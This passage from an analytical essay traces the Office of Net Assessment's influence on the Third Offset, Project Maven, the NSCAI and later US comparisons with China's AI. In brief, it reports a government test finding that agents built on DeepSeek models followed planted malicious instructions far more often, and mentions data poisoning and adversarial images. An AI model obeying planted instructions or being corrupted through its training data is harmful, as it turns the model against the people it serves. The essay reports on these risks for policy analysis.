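One covering letter calls the report the "2014 Summer Study", which may explain the confusion. Work was interested in autonomy before the study. He had written about drones for aircraft carriers at CSBA in 2007 and 2008, and he told the Senate at his 2009 confirmation hearing that a revolution in unmanned technology was near. Since he briefed the board, he may also have influenced it. Kaminski was also a member of the study, so the two outside sources of the Third Offset were not fully separate. The board's most likely contribution was a sharper version of the idea, which Work credited to it in 2017, that putting AI and autonomous systems into the battle network makes the whole network much more effective.

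This leaves ONA a larger role than the RAND history suggests. The citations in *20YY* show that Work already knew the office's main arguments when he became deputy secretary. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea 2025), Grant said that "the old Andrew Marshall clan" had spurred much of the thinking, and that the 20XX games were something of an intellectual foundation for it. Grant was close enough to Work to know, although Manea's question had already suggested Marshall as an influence.

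ONA mattered less once the programme was running. Robert Work relied mainly on a different Pentagon office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, to analyse new capabilities. ONA's main assigned task was to lead wargames about conflicts more than 15 years away, and it helped three other offices choose which games to fund. ONA also had its own briefing, Overmatch, on how American superiority was eroding. The briefing alarmed Senator John McCain and his colleagues, but Grant told Manea that it "really had nothing to do with the Third Offset". Two parts of the Pentagon were giving similar warnings at the same time, so someone reading only the documents could easily mistake one for the source of the other.

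### Whether AI favours the United States

An offset lasts only as long as the rival cannot copy it. Matt Turpin, who worked for the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Gentile and colleagues that preventing copying had become much harder. He gave the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. By his account, the United States had blocked the toy's export to the Soviet Union because its electronics might have helped the Soviet military. By the mid-2010s, he said, China would have been supplying the parts.

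Hasik applied the same point to AI. Companies were doing much of the best work and selling it around the world, so he doubted that the technology would remain an American advantage. He also thought that AI might help China more than the United States, because American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large stockpiles of supplies, which are good targets for intelligent weapons. He compared the risk to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up.

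Hasik also complained that Work kept insisting on new concepts and organisations while the Pentagon mostly bought technology. Grant answered, in the interview with Manea, that American forces would be badly outnumbered near China's coast and had no other edge. He also traced the Army's later concept of multi-domain battle, which combines attacks from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, to meetings under the programme. That is some evidence of new thinking, but it does not answer the objection that China can buy the same technology. Hasik suggested blockading China's sea trade from a distance instead, which would need no technological leap. But a blockade would take time to hurt China, which might hold Taiwan by then.

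Work accepted part of the argument. He told Eliason that the American lead in AI would not last the 30 to 40 years that the lead in stealth and guided weapons had, because the world was now full of "fast followers", and that the United States would have to keep innovating and expect to be surprised. An offset that needs constant renewal is closer to Marshall's idea of long-term competition than to Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons.

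By June 2018 Work was asking whether China was offsetting the United States. He told Muradian that he had perhaps been wrong to call for a third American offset, because the phrase implied that there was time. He saw five parts in China's approach:

- stealing technology, to shorten the development of new weapons
- breaking the American battle network, which matters more to Chinese planners than the number of ships or aircraft they destroy
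- striking first, with large salvoes of missiles that outrange American ones
- using AI to leap ahead once China has reached parity
- keeping some weapons secret until a war begins

Work explained the emphasis on striking first in another interview, *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019). Early hits on a network and its command posts make later ones easier, so each side has a strong incentive to attack first. He and Grant developed the case in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) noted that they now described the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's own offset strategy.

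This was a useful warning, but it fell short of a net assessment. Work inferred the strategy from China's purchases, training and new units, and he acknowledged that the Chinese did not call it an offset. An analyst who shared Marshall's view of rival states as groups of organisations that bargain with each other would hesitate to infer a single plan from this evidence. Work's five-part account also leaves out what the Chinese military does badly. He openly wanted Americans to "run like you're losing".

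### Project Maven

Work wanted an early success that would show soldiers what AI could do for them. In April 2017, three months before he left office, he set up Project Maven, which used software to search drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on the project until its employees protested against taking part in "the business of war" and the company pulled back. This set back a programme that depended on closer ties with Silicon Valley.

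Maven has since grown into a much broader targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

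The number of targets supports Work's expectation that AI would make a battle network much faster. But if the press reports are right, the information about the school was out of date. Speed cannot correct that error and can make it worse, because people who must approve hundreds of targets a day have little time to check each one.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill to advise the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Work was vice chair. Bajraktari directed the staff. The members approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

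In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners dropped the kind of history that Work had used to promote the Third Offset. They wrote that "no comfortable historical reference" captured AI's effect on national security, and that AI was not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, the best-known product of the Second Offset. They described China as "an AI peer", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021), and said the United States had to win the competition. They said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025, a target quoted by Chinascope. They also called for $40 billion of investment in AI research as a "modest down payment", with hundreds of billions to follow, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

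The commissioners wanted the United States to rebuild its capacity to design and make the most advanced chips at home, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China. They also wanted Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the best chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands. This part of their strategy is the closest to net assessment because it picks a field in which China has lasting difficulties and the United States and its allies are strong, and it measures success by the gap between the two sides. However, a two-generation lead in chips is a poor measure of the lead in AI if Chinese engineers learn to do more with older chips.

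The 2025 target set the Pentagon a deadline without comparing its progress with China's, so the department could have met it and still fallen behind. Marshall had also asked which fields the United States could let its rival lead in, because he assumed a limited budget. The commissioners proposed spending much more, and they wanted to win a competition that Marshall had expected to continue whatever either side did. They also drafted laws and executive orders to carry out their advice, whereas a net assessment leaves the choice of policy to the defence secretary.

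Work was the most direct link between ONA and the commission, and his experience shows most clearly in its proposal for a steering committee on emerging technology. The commissioners recommended that the deputy defence secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence lead the committee. The holders of the same three posts had led Work's panel. The match is too exact to be a coincidence, but it is evidence of the Third Offset's influence and not of ONA's, since Work had designed the panel himself.

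The commission's urgency about China likely had other sources. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell computing services to the government. Technology executives could see China's progress in their own markets and did not need Marshall's work to expect a long rivalry. Some of them also stood to gain from federal spending on AI.

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work, with Bajraktari as chief executive. In late 2022 the project published a plan, Offset-X, which Work and Schmidt summarised for *The Atlantic*. 19FortyFive's *Offset-X* (2022) quoted the plan's aim of military and technological superiority over "all potential adversaries" and called the agenda ambitious. That aim is much wider than that of the Cold War offsets, which were meant to counter particular Soviet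 advantages. But the plan also aimed to thwart "China's theories of victory", the problem Work had described to Muradian four years earlier.

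## The Office's 2016 study of AI and later comparisons with China

While Robert Work was running the Third Offset, ONA produced its own study of AI, *(Artificial) Intelligence: What questions should DoD be asking*. It dates from July 2016, eighteen months after Marshall retired. The text does not appear to be public, and outsiders know of it mainly because two later reports drew on it.

Matthew Daniels, an engineer, connects all three. He is not the Owen Daniels who tested AI against the 1992 assessment. His short CSET biography says he advised ONA's director on space and AI. He then became the first technical director for machine learning and AI in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, according to a page about him on the website of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department).

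One idea from the 2016 discussions probably appears again in *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), which describes AI as machines taking on mental work in new and organised ways, as they once took on physical work. Daniels and Chang call this an old idea, but say that Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, brought it to their attention in July 2016 while he was reviewing a Pentagon summer study. Their note doesn't name the study, but the month and description fit ONA's.

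### The 2017 Harvard study

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan adapted ONA's framework in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), which they wrote at Harvard for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence. Allen and Chan thanked Daniels, who was at ONA, for his help.

They divided AI's effects into military, information and economic superiority. They expected AI to give rich states new weapons and to make some existing ones affordable for everyone else. A small armed group, for example, could use a long-distance delivery drone to carry a bomb, as a crude cruise missile. In information, AI would help analysts sift data but would also make forged audio and video cheap to produce. In economics, automation could bring a new industrial revolution and put many people out of work.

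Without ONA's text, outsiders cannot tell how much of this Allen and Chan changed. They recommended wargames about AI and long-term strategic analysis. ONA had funded wargames and long-term analysis since the 1970s, but many defence reports recommend them.

They also proposed three goals for American policy: keep the technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and mitigate catastrophic risk. The third is unusual in a study of national advantage and may reflect Matheny's interests more than ONA's, since he had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Matheny later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 and sat on the NSCAI with Work. CSET then hired Daniels and published his paper with Ben Chang.

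### What AI does to national power

ONA's influence on *National Power After AI* is better documented than its influence on any other public report on AI. Daniels and Chang say the report "benefitted directly" from the 2016 study. They cite a 1994 memo by Marshall twice, and Chang held a fellowship named after him. The people they thank for comments include Greg Allen and a James Baker, presumably ONA's director.

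Daniels and Chang define power as a state's capability, relative to others, to achieve what it wants in international affairs. Scholars have tried for decades to turn this into a formula, and a 2011 survey counted 69 attempts. Daniels and Chang think the search is hopeless because power depends on who is competing and over what. They take their example from Marshall. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, but it built a navy that could challenge the American one. American output had a lot to do with Japan's eventual defeat, so population and output were a fair guide to the war's result. But American military planners in 1938 needed to know how much trouble Japan could cause first, and these measures were a poor guide to that.

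Daniels and Chang argued that a major invention can change the sources of power in three ways. One is by adding new elements, as railways made steel important and the internal combustion engine made oil important. For AI, one new element is compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than 300,000-fold. But owning computers isn't enough. The US Department of Energy has some of the world's fastest, but many were designed for other work and had security rules that made them hard for other agencies to use. Daniels and Chang thought renting commercial computing might serve the government better.

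An invention can also change how much an existing element matters. AI can do routine mental work, such as searching images or working out which engines need repair, so a large population may matter less to an army than it used to. Good scientists may matter more, because AI helps each one get more done. Daniels and Chang cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes about as accurately as slow and difficult laboratory methods.

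Finally, an invention can change the intermediate goals through which states pursue security and wealth. Before industrialisation, rulers usually had to conquer others to get richer, but afterwards they could build factories instead. Daniels and Chang apply this to Taiwan. If AI systems could decisively sway mass opinion, China might conclude that propaganda was its best chance of absorbing the island, and an American fleet built to stop an invasion would then be designed for the wrong threat. They admit that the more powerful forms of AI persuasion are speculative.

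Their other example of changed goals, surveillance, is better supported. More than 1.5 per cent of East Germans worked for the secret police or informed for it. The same share of China's population would be about 21 million people. Cameras and software can do much of that work for less, so governments that once found tight control too expensive may start to want it.

### Why they reject a simple race

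Daniels and Chang give two reasons to doubt many analysts' assumption that whichever country adopts AI soonest and most widely will win. The first is that AI brings new problems and weaknesses. An enemy can corrupt the data a system learns from or show it an image designed to make it fail, and engineers often can't explain why a system did what it did. A military that adopts such systems faster than it can test them may become weaker.

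They put more weight on the second reason, that AI changes the value of each side's existing advantages. For example, if Red has 10,000 image analysts and Blue has 2,000, and each analyst can check 100 pictures a day, Red checks a million and Blue 200,000, a lead of five to one. Then, on the same day, both sides each install software that checks another 5 million pictures a day. Red now checks 6 million and Blue 5.2 million, so Red's lead has shrunk to about 15 per cent even though both adopted the software at the same time. Red's large workforce has lost most of its value, and the balance will now depend mainly on who can run more of the software.

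This is Marshall's question about lasting advantages, with the addition that technology can end them. It is also convenient, because almost any outcome fits it. The paper gives few dates or quantities and presents its analysis as a first step, but it does make long-run predictions. It predicts that China's energetic organisations will serve the country well for 10 to 20 years, until the damage from enforced conformity outweighs this benefit, and that rigid institutions will hold the United States back over the next decade. After that, it predicts that the United States will be in the better position. American readers will find this encouraging, but the prediction rests on a broad historical argument about open societies and very little on AI.

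### The framework and the position in late 2026

Compute has become as important as Daniels and Chang expected. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as earlier governments restricted oil. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump White House describes the United States as the world leader in data centre construction, hardware performance and models, and sets out to keep that lead.

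The claim holds for models in December 2026, although a government's praise of its own side is weak evidence. The strongest publicly available models are American. China has the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, but they are some months behind. How much that gap matters depends on how a country uses the models. A half-year lead matters a lot for finding flaws in an enemy's software, but very little if the army's purchases take five years.

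The American lead in compute also has a weak foundation. Chilukuri (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines needed to print them. The Dutch monopoly helps Washington because the Netherlands is an ally, but the Taiwanese factories are on an island that China claims. A count of each country's chips would show a comfortable American lead but omit this risk.

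Daniels and Chang did not predict how important energy would become. Their list of new elements includes data, skilled people, compute and well-adapted organisations, but not electricity, which data centres now need in enormous quantities. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The White House conceded in its plan that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built up its grid. Their framework can easily accommodate this change, because electricity is an old element that has become more important, but it did not help them predict it. Abundant electricity also offsets some of China's trouble with chips. If Chinese chips need twice the electricity for the same work, China can still run them, provided it can make enough.

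Their forecast about scientists is now in some doubt. They wrote that AI might one day solve problems that the best human minds had not, and it has since solved some, including famous open problems in mathematics. The country with the best scientists gains most while AI makes scientists more productive, but the advantage moves to the country with the most compute if AI begins to replace them. Both are now happening, in different fields.

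Adoption and organisation are the hardest to judge. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027, but officials have a strong incentive to report that they met it. In April 2024 the Chinese military broke up its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare for only eight years, and divided the work among three new forces. This may mean that the military corrects its mistakes quickly, or that it still hasn't found an arrangement that works. The American record is no clearer. The Pentagon has used AI in war on a large scale, through Maven, but in 2025 it closed and then restored the Office of Net Assessment, whose job includes studying such questions.

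### Who compares the two countries now

Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, Work's former think tank, proposed a new office for the job. He argued that Washington had been surprised by the loss of chip manufacturing, then by the spread of Chinese 5G networks, and was about to be surprised by biotechnology. He blamed a gap between agencies. The intelligence agencies study technology only abroad, the Commerce Department studies it mostly at home, and White House staff have no time. ONA looked at both sides, but only for their effect on the military. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until House Republicans cut its funding in 1995.

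The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted unanimously in 2023 for a bill to create an Office of Technology Net Assessment, but Congress had not passed it when Chilukuri wrote. The office's analysts would combine public information about American companies, workers and laboratories with secret information about foreign ones. On biotechnology, for instance, they would count American geneticists and look for fragile supply chains, then compare the results with intelligence on China.

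This is close to Marshall's method, and Chilukuri opens with the founding of ONA, so Marshall's influence is clear. Chilukuri's diagnosis is less convincing, because he picked his three surprises with hindsight and a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The armed services mostly didn't reorganise, though ONA spent decades telling them to.

In its July 2025 plan, the White House ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep updating their assessments of how widely the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. It called these "AI net assessments", four months after Hegseth had closed the office that invented the method. It also ordered the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions.

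CAISI published its first such comparison in September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American models on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models lagged on performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted malicious instructions. The results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they are a narrow comparison of the two countries, and CAISI is part of the US government.

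Members of Congress have proposed requiring more assessments of Chinese AI. A bill introduced in December 2025 would require a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems. AIP's *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025) lists a single Republican co-sponsor for the bill. Dang reports in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* that a House draft of the 2027 foreign affairs budget would give the State Department 180 days to compare Chinese and American AI, name the leading Chinese companies, and measure China's progress towards systems that do research and improve themselves without people. The department would also have to compare how the two countries handle safety and security risks.

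| Comparison | Covers both sides | Covers trends | Covers weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Net Assessment (proposed) | yes | yes | yes, on both sides |
| Pentagon and intelligence assessments of adoption | yes | yes, if they update them | only slow adoption |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | yes | no | mainly China's |
| National Intelligence Estimate (bill) | China only | probably | China's, if any |
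| State Department report (draft bill) | yes | yes | safety and security risks |

The best design in the table is the one that Congress had not approved when Chilukuri made his case. The State Department report is second best, but a single report covers only one moment, and benchmarks are a poor way to learn about power stations or army procurement. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill to make permanent the technology assessment office inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. That would restore some of what Congress lost in 1995, but it would not fill the gap, because the office's task is to analyse new technologies and policy options, not to compare two rivals.

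### Whether comparison encourages a race

Some researchers think the whole exercise does harm. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), argued that even talk of a race is dangerous, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for governments to work together. If Americans overestimate China, they may take risks to stay ahead, and Chinese officials who see this will feel they have to hurry too.

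ONA's job included finding out how close rivals were to the United States, and one model of AI competition suggests that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions, while one that knows nothing about its rivals' capabilities has less to gain from doing so.

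The model depends on the assumption that the first team to finish wins nearly everything. Daniels and Chang reject that assumption, and if they are right, the pressure to cut corners is weaker. An accurate comparison can also calm people down, because in the same model a leader who knows that the gap is wide can be careful and still expect to finish first.

Defenders of net assessment reply that diagnosing a rivalry does not commit anyone to racing, and history gives them some support. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, a field in which the United States was strong, partly for the competitive reason that cheap germ weapons would have helped weaker states more. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Washington was still tightening its controls on chips. Allen and Chan listed reducing catastrophic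 risk among their goals, and Daniels and Chang wanted the United States to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, with tests that would make accidents less likely.

I find the reply sound as logic and weaker as a description of Washington.

The Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance", in a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments by its researchers. The plan adopted this view before anyone had carried out the net assessments it ordered. Officials who already assume a race will tend to read a narrow American lead as a reason to hurry and a wide one as proof that hurrying works. The House draft at least asks for a comparison of safety practices, which could show the two governments where they face the same risks.
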